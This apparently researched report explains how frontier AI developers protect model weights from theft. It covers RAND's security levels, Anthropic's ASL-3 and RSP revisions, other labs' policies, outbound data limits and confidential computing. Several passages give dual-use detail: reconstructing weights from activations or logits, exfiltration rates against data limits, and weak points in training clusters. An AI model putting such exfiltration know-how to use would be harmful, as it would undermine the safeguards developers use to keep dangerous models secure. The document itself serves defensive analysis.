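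RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to limit the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Limiting the number of people with access to the weights makes it less likely that an attacker will compromise one of them. Suppose an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance each year of bribing, blackmailing or impersonating any given person with access. The chance of succeeding with at least one person in a year is then about 63% if 1,000 people have access, and about 2% if 20 do.

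If every copy needs the approval of two people, the attacker must compromise at least two. The chance of this is 26% for the list of 1,000 and about 0.02% for the list of 20, so two-party authorisation helps much more when the list is short. The calculation understates the risk because it treats each person as independent, but one convincing email may fool both approvers, and two colleagues may share a grievance.

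RAND applies two-party authorisation to code as well as to copying. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, including the software that controls access to the weights. Many development systems have a "force" option for emergencies, and some let an administrator edit the files directly. RAND says that neither should work for code that protects the weights, since either would bypass the approval rule. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND acknowledges may cause significant delay.

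An attacker who can log in as an employee gets that employee's access, so the login needs strong protection. From SL2, RAND requires a hardware security key, a small device that the employee plugs in or taps. The key signs a fresh challenge tied to the website's address, so a signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one. A code sent by text message is weaker because a fake login page can collect it and pass it to the real page within seconds. Staff must use the key for every sensitive action, or at least again after a short interval such as 60 seconds, so an intruder who finds an unlocked laptop has little time.

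At SL3, RAND also requires everyone's access permissions to expire. A researcher who changes teams loses access unless someone renews it, and an attacker who steals an old account may no longer be able to open anything with it.

RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights, which is hard to reconcile with running models in rented data centres. Confidential computing could keep the data centre's staff from reading the weights in memory, but RAND doesn't ask for it until SL4. A developer at SL3 that rents its servers therefore relies partly on those staff not to read the weights.

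At SL1 the company logs which account opened the weights and when. At SL2 it records every sensitive interaction in a log that can be added to but not edited, so an intruder cannot erase the evidence. At SL3 staff also read samples of the log, and software looks for unusual patterns such as a jump in traffic or a connection that stays open too long. Logging rarely stops a theft by itself, but it is most useful against slow attacks, which the company can interrupt, and against employees who know they are being watched.

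An insider-threat programme covers the people whom the system has reason to trust. RAND recommends background checks on all employees, and an extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights or other sensitive systems. Employees should know how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes before the arrest, which is a good reason to make reporting easy. But in most cases no one is known to have noticed anything, even though the report covers only employees who were caught.

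The company can also set up honeypots, which are traps such as a fake weights file on a poorly protected server. No employee has a reason to open the file, so opening it triggers an alarm. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 but reports that many experts consider them ineffective. RAND puts more emphasis on testing, in which an elite outside team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's login, and then tries to reach the weights.

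RAND sets the size of the security team at two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, so a company of 3,000 would need 150. A fast-growing developer could take longer to hire these people than to install the software.

### Using a model without reading it

Even with a short access list, dozens of people could copy the weights if the system gave them the file. Under RAND's SL3, even authorised users therefore may not read the weights directly. They work through software that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three ways to build it.

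One way to use the model is through a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed. This is easy for customers because they only send and receive text. Researchers who train the model further need two functions, neither of which returns any weights. The first takes the numbers that represent a piece of text, runs them through the model and returns the output of the last layer. The second works backwards, taking a description of how that output should change and returning how the input would have to change.

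The review is difficult because functions that look harmless can leak weights. For example, someone could copy an entire model by repeatedly calling a function that returns one weight, given its position in the file. RAND also warns against letting researchers write their own loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, if the system then shows them the score. A researcher could set the score equal to a chosen weight and so learn its value. RAND allows the public function to return logits as well as text, which seems too permissive because outsiders have already used a public interface to recover part of several OpenAI models. A company could reserve logits for users who need them.

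Another option is to let researchers run any code next to the weights while limiting how much data can leave. The last option is a room with no outside connections, where engineers can do anything with the weights but cannot take storage devices in or out.

Each approach slows research differently. The fixed functions are quick to use, but a new kind of experiment needs a new function and a new review. Freely written code with limited output needs no review of each experiment, but the results must be small. The room allows almost any work, but only by people inside it, and RAND expects it to be expensive and hard to scale. A sensible company would use all three and assign each project the least flexible option that meets its needs.

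The initial setup takes the most effort. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives full access to the weights, so it meets none of the three requirements. AI developers have to rebuild those tools or do without them.

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, have the same difficulty. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that technical, legal and physical safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks when evaluators get deeper access, but that companies may lack staff with the knowledge and time to set them up. A reviewed interface built for the company's own researchers could also serve evaluators, which would spread the cost of building it over both uses.

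### One research request under weak and strong controls

Suppose an interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside models, wants to know how a model represents dangerous chemicals. She needs the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces while the model processes a text. She does not need the weights, but under weak controls she gets them anyway, because the easiest way to record activations is to load the whole model into her own tool.

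| Step | Weak controls | Strong controls | Attack that the strong control blocks or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Password and a code by text message | Hardware security key | A fake login page that captures her credentials |
| Getting permission | Permanent access to every checkpoint | Access to one model for two weeks | Use of her account after the project ends |
| Loading the model | She copies a checkpoint to a shared server | The job runs on a dedicated machine that already holds the weights | Theft of a forgotten copy, or a break-in through another program on the server |
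| Installing tools | She downloads a package from the internet | A second person and the security team approve the code | A package with a hidden backdoor |
| Recording activations | Her tool can read every weight | The interface accepts a text and a layer number and returns only activations | A bribe or threat to make her copy the file |
| Taking the results away | Unlimited download | The system counts and limits what leaves | Slow reconstruction of the weights from many results |
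| Afterwards | A log that administrators can edit and nobody reads | A permanent log that staff sample | Repeated small thefts |

The limit on results matters because activations reveal information about the weights. Much of a model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers by a large table of weights. If a table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, someone who sees the numbers going in and coming out for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs can calculate the whole table with ordinary algebra. An interface that returns unlimited activations from both sides of every table would eventually let a user reconstruct the model.

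But rebuilding a table from its inputs and outputs takes a lot of data. At two bytes per number, a list of 10,000 numbers is 20 kilobytes, so the 20,000 lists needed for one table come to 400 megabytes. RAND suggests a monthly allowance of one gigabyte per researcher, which is enough to rebuild two tables. A model with a trillion parameters has the equivalent of 10,000 tables, so a single dishonest researcher would need more than 300 years to rebuild it.

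RAND's example figures offer less protection against a group. If 50 accounts had an allowance, as in RAND's example, together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year. In the same passage, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is ten gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. A company should therefore set the total first and then divide it among its researchers.

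The same allowance also restricts honest research. One gigabyte holds the activations of a single layer for about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough to study a few hundred prompts. Some interpretability methods train a second model on activations from a billion tokens or more, which take up at least 20 terabytes at 20 kilobytes per token. The researcher would have to do that analysis on the protected machine and take away only the findings. She can still do the research, but she has to plan it in advance and can't browse the raw data on her own computer.

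Some attacks would get past all the strong controls in the table. For example, an intruder with a zero-day in the interface could take over the protected machine and read its memory. Each of the two independent layers at SL3 should therefore hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if either one breaks.

### What general security standards leave out

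Many technology companies already pass security audits, but these audits do not by themselves show that the companies' model weights are safe. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 give the company considerable freedom to define which systems the audit covers, so a buyer should first check whether those include the systems that store the weights.

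In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compared widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and SP 800-53, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. FAI concluded that the standards were not written for AI training, though they work well in their intended settings and many of their controls remain essential. Its findings about SP 800-53 are also relevant to FedRAMP, which draws its controls from that standard.

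Ordinary data centres concentrate their defences on traffic that enters or leaves, and they divide the internal network into zones with checkpoints between them. In a training cluster, thousands of accelerators constantly exchange enormous amounts of data. FAI found that these internal networks lack the points where a company would normally inspect or block traffic. An intruder who gets inside may therefore be able to move around without passing a checkpoint.

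The management network is another weak point. Each server usually contains a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. An attacker who took over the system that manages these controllers could compromise the whole cluster at once. FAI wants companies to isolate the management network and treat it as one of their most sensitive systems. The firmware, the software built into chips and network cards, also needs checking. But only a few companies make the main AI components, so buyers have little power to demand better security from them.

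General standards do not suit checkpoints well because checkpoints are both backups and portable copies of the model. An administrator who treats them only as backups will want to keep many and make them easy to restore, but SL3 requires the opposite. FAI found that existing standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints or protection against tampering. It recommends guarding the systems that store them as strictly as the company's most privileged systems.

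Detection is also harder in a training cluster, because monitoring tools that work in an office network may not keep up with the volume of data. The usual response to an alarm is to disconnect the affected machines, but in a cluster that can interrupt a very expensive training run. Managers will be tempted to wait until they are certain, which gives a thief more time. FAI recommends written plans for AI-specific incidents such as weight theft, which would let a company decide in advance when to stop a run.

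FAI proposes more broadly to start with the SP 800-53 controls that NIST selected for high-impact systems, then write an overlay that adapts them to AI clusters. RAND's SL3 controls, published six months later, also adapt SP 800-53 for AI. An adapted catalogue can add checkpoints to the list of protected assets or require two people to approve a firmware update, but no product yet exists that can inspect accelerator traffic at full speed. Until someone builds one, companies have to compensate by keeping other uses off the cluster and tightly controlling its outer boundary.

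FAI also limited its analysis to training sites with a single owner, and it expects the problems to multiply once inference and other forms of ownership are included.

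## Developers' own standards and Anthropic's limit on outbound data

RAND's lists are advice, so each developer decides which attackers to prepare for and which safeguards to build. Anthropic has explained its choices in enough detail for outsiders to examine them. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, originally relied on if-then commitments, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains. If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, for example against misuse and the theft of weights. Anthropic calls these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

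Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is required for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this capability, though it had not established that it did. It introduced the safeguards as a precaution and kept the option of returning to ASL-2.

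ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard relies on filters that scan conversations with the model and block dangerous answers. The security standard is meant to stop thieves from getting a copy of the model without those filters. After consulting weapons experts, Anthropic concluded that most of the danger comes from help with long projects that take many conversations, and a thief with a private copy could hold as many as they liked.

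### Who is in scope

The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy lists which attackers this covers:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists and terrorist organisations | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods |
| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days |
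| Corporate espionage teams | Employees who have access to systems that process weights, or can request it |
| Employees without such access | Employees whom a state has recruited or coerced |
| State programmes' broad, untargeted attacks | |

Anthropic leaves out states and the ten or so strongest other groups because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This is a judgement about what those attackers would gain, not about whether they want the weights. It is plausible for biological weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratory needs little help from Opus 4. It is less convincing for other uses, since a state might want a model for hacking or to help its own companies catch up. Anthropic has since built models with much stronger hacking abilities.

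Anthropic narrowed the scope of the standard shortly before activating it. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect that day, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote.

The change is larger than that suggests because the policy defines "sophisticated" by an employee's access, not their skill. A junior researcher who can request the weights for an afternoon counts as a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the finance department counts as a basic one. Version 2.2 therefore excludes the employees best placed to take the weights. This exclusion is narrow if 20 employees can request access, but it covers much of the company if 1,000 can.

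ASL-3 is therefore not equivalent to RAND's SL3, despite the shared number. SL3 is meant to stop a disgruntled employee who has access to the weights. Anthropic has safeguards against such employees but doesn't claim that those safeguards are sufficient.

The definition is also unclear about employees of Anthropic's cloud providers. A technician who can open a server cabinet has physical access to a machine that processes weights but no permission to read them. The standard probably covers this person, because otherwise it would exclude a large workforce that Anthropic doesn't employ. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protections against insiders.

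### The safeguards Anthropic named

Anthropic considered six kinds of attack: compromised employee devices, supply chain attacks, physical attacks, attacks on cloud systems, escalation from limited to greater access, and data exfiltration. It introduced more than 100 new controls against them. This figure isn't comparable with the 262 in RAND's SL3 list, because Anthropic counted only additions to its ASL-2 controls and the two organisations may split the same measure into different numbers of controls. Anthropic described four of its additions in some detail.

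One control is two-party authorisation. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

Anthropic also uses binary allowlisting on employees' devices. It says that this, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". Limiting the claim in this way is reasonable, because an attacker with a zero-day exploit for an approved program does not need to install a new one.

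Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing code in the repositories that contain weights or security systems. Some changes need additional reviews, specific teams are responsible for critical files, and every change must be cryptographically signed. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This meets RAND's two-person rule for sensitive code only if Claude's review is in addition to the human ones. Using Claude this way also makes it part of the defence of its own weights, which is a reason to keep it away from the most sensitive code.

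The fourth addition is a limit on outbound data. Anthropic called it more experimental than the other three, which follow established practice. In October 2024, the company listed 17 security measures it planned for ASL-3, and this limit wasn't among them.

One of those planned measures was to give researchers good tools "without direct access to model weights", but Anthropic's description of its main ASL-3 controls does not mention it. In February 2026, the company was still considering a trial in which all work with its models, including research and training, would use an interface instead of the raw weights. *Previous goals* (2026) lists this trial among several candidate projects, but the company chose two others. The proposal suggests that some staff still worked with raw weights nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, which RAND's SL3 benchmark allows only in an isolated room.

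The evidence Anthropic offered in 2025 mostly concerns effort and process. Security and "security-adjacent" staff made up 5.2% of its employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% that the standard anticipated and just above RAND's 5%. The company had general security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and hired testers carried out simulated attacks. Anthropic didn't publish how far those testers got. It said it was working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some staff or systems were evidently not yet following them.

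### How a limit on outbound data works

The charts, logs, test results and code that researchers need to take out of a cluster usually come to megabytes or a few gigabytes, far less than the weights. If the developer limits outbound data to what legitimate work needs, a thief has to remove the weights slowly, and the security team has longer to notice.

The time needed is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave. One terabyte is a trillion bytes, or eight trillion bits:

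| Total rate allowed out | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years |
| 317 bytes a second | 100 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's suggestion that the data leaving in a year should total no more than 1% of the size of the weights. At ten kilobytes a second, a thief could take almost a third of the weights in a year.

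A limit is only useful if someone notices the theft before it is complete. If the security team needs a week to spot and stop an unusual flow of data, a thief can take 605 gigabytes, about 60% of the file, at one megabyte a second, but only six gigabytes, or 0.6%, at ten kilobytes a second. A partial copy is worth much less than a complete one because the model needs every layer to produce an answer. A company that detects intrusions slowly therefore needs a lower limit.

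As with researchers' allowances, the limit has to apply to total outbound data and not just to each connection. Anthropic reports that introducing its limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This is a benefit even if the limit is still too high to stop a theft.

Anthropic's limits on outbound data were probably too high in May 2025, when the company called them "preliminary". *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company expects to lower them enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise taken over much of its systems. Because Anthropic gave this goal but no figures, nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table applies to its limits.

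A finished model has to leave the research cluster to reach the data centres that serve customers, and any limit low enough to be useful would make a terabyte transfer too slow. The developer therefore needs an exception for approved transfers, and a thief will try to exploit it. A separate route that carries only encrypted weights to a fixed list of destinations, with two people approving each transfer, would be safer than temporarily raising the limit for the whole cluster. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and it fails if an intruder can change the setting. The draft standard for Security Level 5 addresses this last problem with a physical cap.

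### Why a public service is harder to limit

A service that answers customers' questions has to send out data constantly. If it produces one million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, it sends out four megabytes a second, or a terabyte in just under three days. The developer can't set the limit on outbound data below this rate without turning customers away.

Three days is the worst case because it assumes that stolen data replaces every answer, which customers would notice immediately. If stolen data made up 1% of the flow, moving a terabyte would take about 290 days. A good security team would have a chance to catch the theft in that time, but the model might still be valuable when the transfer finished.

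The developer can set much lower limits for individual machines. A server that produces 1,000 tokens a second needs to send out only four kilobytes a second. At that rate, an intruder who controlled only that server would need almost eight years to take a terabyte. Limits on each server therefore make sense even when the whole service has a high limit, although an intruder who controls many servers can combine their allowances.

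Researchers have found that compression can shorten all these times considerably, so a developer should not base its limit on the uncompressed size of the weights. Others have proposed that developers detect leaks by rerunning a sample of requests and checking whether the model would have produced the answers that were sent out.

Anthropic has a related prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals (Anthropic, 2026). While developing it, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. This has revealed one very rare and harmless fault. Anthropic says this work is meant to detect attackers who modify a model, so it doesn't show that the system would detect weights leaking out.

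### From requirements to goals

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and the company revised it four times by July. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes these plans and recommendations for protecting weights:

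| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft, and a strong argument that small teams would not become more dangerous through theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
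| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Finish experimental security projects, and record and analyse all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive |

Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 on its own. Its own plan, in the first row, refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls" and no longer names the outbound limit or two-party authorisation. Anthropic promises that its measures will stay at least as robust and that it will publish updates in regular Risk Reports. It adds in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

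The later revisions did not add a firm commitment on SL4. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 clarified or changed the thresholds for automated research and new weapons, which affects when the SL4 recommendation applies. Version 3.2 gave more power over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic.

Anthropic separates its plans from its recommendations because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. This argument applies better to pausing than to protecting weights, because securing Anthropic's weights protects them even if its rivals do nothing.

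The argument still partly applies to weights. Strict security slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind. And if several companies have similar models, a thief can steal from the one with the weakest defences, so Anthropic's spending would protect Anthropic but do little to keep the capability from the thief. But this is true only while the models are similar, because a developer that is clearly ahead has capabilities that thieves can't get elsewhere.

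The policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company may rarely have clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, and it acknowledges that it will often have to use its judgement.

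### Progress on the roadmap

The roadmap sets out Anthropic's goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. The main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 the company added physical security at data centres and the security of the underlying machines, because it is building more of its own data centres and so relies less on cloud providers to guard the buildings.

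Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its policy recommends roughly SL4 for such models, but the deadline for its broad security improvements is several months later. The company expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by the time such models exist, but even meeting all of them would not necessarily achieve SL4.

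Anthropic also tested how its research would work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to free staff for the broader improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, run real workloads in them to measure how much productivity fell, and begun to introduce some of the controls in its own systems. It now plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes didn't focus on the physical security that such a network would need. The research seems to have made Anthropic more optimistic about isolating inference, but it has not yet shown that researchers could do all their work on isolated networks.

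### What the Risk Reports add

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, appeared in February and runs to roughly 100 pages, including an appendix of about two pages on weight security. The report's summary lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections and rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". That rating depends on filters and monitoring as well as weight security, so it isn't an estimate of how likely a theft is.

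Anthropic's August 2026 risk report showed that its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The risk report also disclosed that contractors had used a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, though nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

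According to the same commentary, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is the public product and has broader filters, while only invited customers can use Mythos 5. Neither the filters nor the invitation list would restrict someone who stole the weights, so every server that runs Fable 5 needs the level of protection that Mythos 5 requires.

Anthropic also has at least one stronger model that it has not released. The August report calls it "Model 2", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it has no current plans to release the model externally. Keeping a model internal means that fewer sites hold its weights, but it may also make those weights more attractive to thieves, because nobody can buy access to the same abilities.

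Outside checks are limited. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company has followed its own procedures, but does not assess the results. Anthropic could therefore pass with weak security if it had written the required reports. A separate document covers its legal duties, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes that document as its compliance framework for California's SB 53 and other rules.

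### What the other large developers promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) have published safety policies of their own. They describe security in different terms, which makes it difficult to compare them:

| Developer and policy | Protection named | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Its own "High" security standard; the "Critical" standard was still to be written | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
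| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 | SL2 for serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for greatly accelerating AI research, SL4 for automating it |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Restricted access and protection against hacking and exfiltration | "High" or "critical" risk of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons |
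| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker | None; xAI said it already had this protection |

Google DeepMind's version is the easiest to interpret because it uses RAND's levels. It is less demanding than Anthropic's for models that could seriously help with biological weapons. Google DeepMind recommended SL2, which is meant to stop individual professional hackers, while Anthropic's ASL-3, which is triggered by a similar ability, is also meant to stop organised crime. Both companies said that what they do may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures.

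For its most dangerous models, Meta promised to prevent hacking and exfiltration only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company free to decide that a safeguard costs too much. xAI named a clear class of attacker but gave little indication of how anyone could check whether it had succeeded. Neither xAI's promise nor Anthropic's ASL-3 covers attacks by states that specifically target the company.

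OpenAI's policy was to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, Axios reports. It also strengthened its security requirements and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them.

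This was a narrower step than halting development, since work that met the new requirements could continue. It still matters for weight security because it applied before release, when a model's late checkpoints are already worth stealing. The episode also shows the difficulty of leaving the highest standard unwritten, since OpenAI had to strengthen its controls when it already had a model that might need them.

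### Outside assessments

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using what the companies had made public. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

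A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria. The company may still protect its weights. Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a precise description of a defence helps attackers. But this doesn't explain all the zeros, because a company can publish some facts that don't reveal how its systems work, such as the class of attacker it prepares for, the share of its staff who work on security, and whether an outside team managed to reach the weights.

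The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes broader grades in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The grades cover many areas, from safety research to governance, so a company could improve its grade without making its weights harder to steal.

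Anthropic's decision to replace firm requirements with goals has also had a mixed reception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, judges that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points apply to weight security. A promise to reach SL4 that Anthropic expected to break would have misled governments and customers. But now that the promise is gone, Anthropic can build a model for which it recommends SL4 and protect it with weaker defences without breaking its policy.

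## How confidential computing protects weights in use

Disk encryption stops protecting the weights once a server decrypts them and loads them into memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can copy them. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but it is not yet practical for inference on frontier-scale models.

Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine. Other programs and the operating system can't read its memory, and administrators can't use debugging tools to pause and inspect a program running inside it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running in the TEE. Someone elsewhere can check this statement before sending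 the TEE anything secret.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how a developer could serve a model from TEEs in someone else's data centre. It is a reference design, not a description of how Anthropic serves Claude.

### Who has to trust whom

The design involves a model owner, a data owner and an infrastructure provider. The model owner is usually the developer, the data owner is the customer who sends prompts, and the provider runs the machines. Without a TEE, each depends on the others' good behaviour:

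| Party | What it wants to protect | What it has to trust without a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights and the model's design | That the provider's staff won't copy the weights and that nobody else can break into the machines |
| Data owner | Prompts and answers | That neither the provider nor the model owner will read or keep them |
| Infrastructure provider | Its machines and its other customers | That the model owner's software is harmless |

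NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, describes the technology and the provider's concern in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. With a TEE, the model owner no longer has to trust the provider's staff with the weights, but does have to trust the chip maker, the program inside the TEE and the service that holds the decryption key. The staff can still switch off the machine or refuse to start it.

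A confidential computing system can protect the model's weights, the customer's data, or both. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, says neither it nor cloud providers can see what customers send to its Model Vault service. That claim is about prompts and answers, and the protection it describes would be just as useful to customers if anyone could download the weights. A security standard that requires "confidential computing" should therefore specify that it must protect the weights.

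### One launch, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run a one-terabyte model on a rented server with eight NVIDIA accelerators. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, runs the developer's serving program in a simulated computer called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host, meaning the rest of the server's software, does not have. The accelerators also have a protected mode.

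Before the launch, the developer encrypts the weights, puts them on the provider's ordinary disks, and keeps the decryption key in a key service. The developer also records a measurement of the serving program and sets which measurements the key service will accept. A measurement is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program in any way. The program contains no secrets, so it doesn't matter who reads it.

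The first safeguard is a unique secret key that NVIDIA burns into each accelerator chip during manufacture. The key stops an attacker from passing off a software imitation as a real accelerator and having the weights delivered to it. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the key, and a chain of further certificates links this one to NVIDIA's root certificate. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced this process on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator by intercepting messages between its software and hardware. The paper found that the program checking the chain uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The program also checks with NVIDIA that none of the certificates has been revoked.

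When the accelerator starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it, and it measures the firmware and its settings. An attacker who writes firmware to copy memory out cannot run it without that signature. An old signed version with a known flaw may still run, but its measurement will show which version it is. The main processor similarly measures the virtual machine, including the serving program.

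The key service, or a verifier working with it, now sends a single-use random number. The virtual machine collects signed reports containing that number from the processor and the accelerators. An H100's report also has room for 64 measurements. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the random number prevents replay. If an attacker resends a valid report recorded from an uncompromised server last week, it will contain the wrong number.

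The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values. NVIDIA publishes the values for its firmware, and the developer supplies those for the serving program. If an administrator adds even one line to the serving program to write the decrypted weights to disk, the program's measurement changes and the verifier rejects it. The verifier should also reject a TEE running in debug mode, which lets outsiders watch what happens inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the weights can be decrypted in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too.

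If everything matches, the key service releases the key that decrypts the weights. This key has to travel through the host, which an attacker may control, so the key service encrypts it with a public key that the serving program had included in its attestation. The program generates a fresh key pair for this purpose, and only the program has the private key. An attacker who forwards a genuine attestation to get the weights' key therefore receives a message he can't decrypt.

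The program then fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the protected memory. An administrator who copies the disk or dumps the server's memory gets only encrypted data. According to documentation from Tinfoil, which sells confidential hosting for AI, attestation covers the code and configuration present at startup, but weights usually arrive later. The program should therefore check the weights against a separate fingerprint. This check stops an attacker from substituting a sabotaged model, though it does little to keep the weights secret.

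The weights still have to travel from the main processor to the accelerators over PCIe, a connection inside the server. Researchers have shown that someone who taps this connection can reconstruct a model from the traffic. The processor and each accelerator therefore agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The processor encrypts the data and places it in a buffer that the host can read, and the accelerator fetches the data and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. A counter that advances with every transfer makes old data useless if an attacker resends it. A firewall in the accelerator keeps the host from reading the protected region directly.

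The one-terabyte model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so the accelerators must also exchange data with each other. Blackwell hardware, the generation after the H100, encrypts those links too, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

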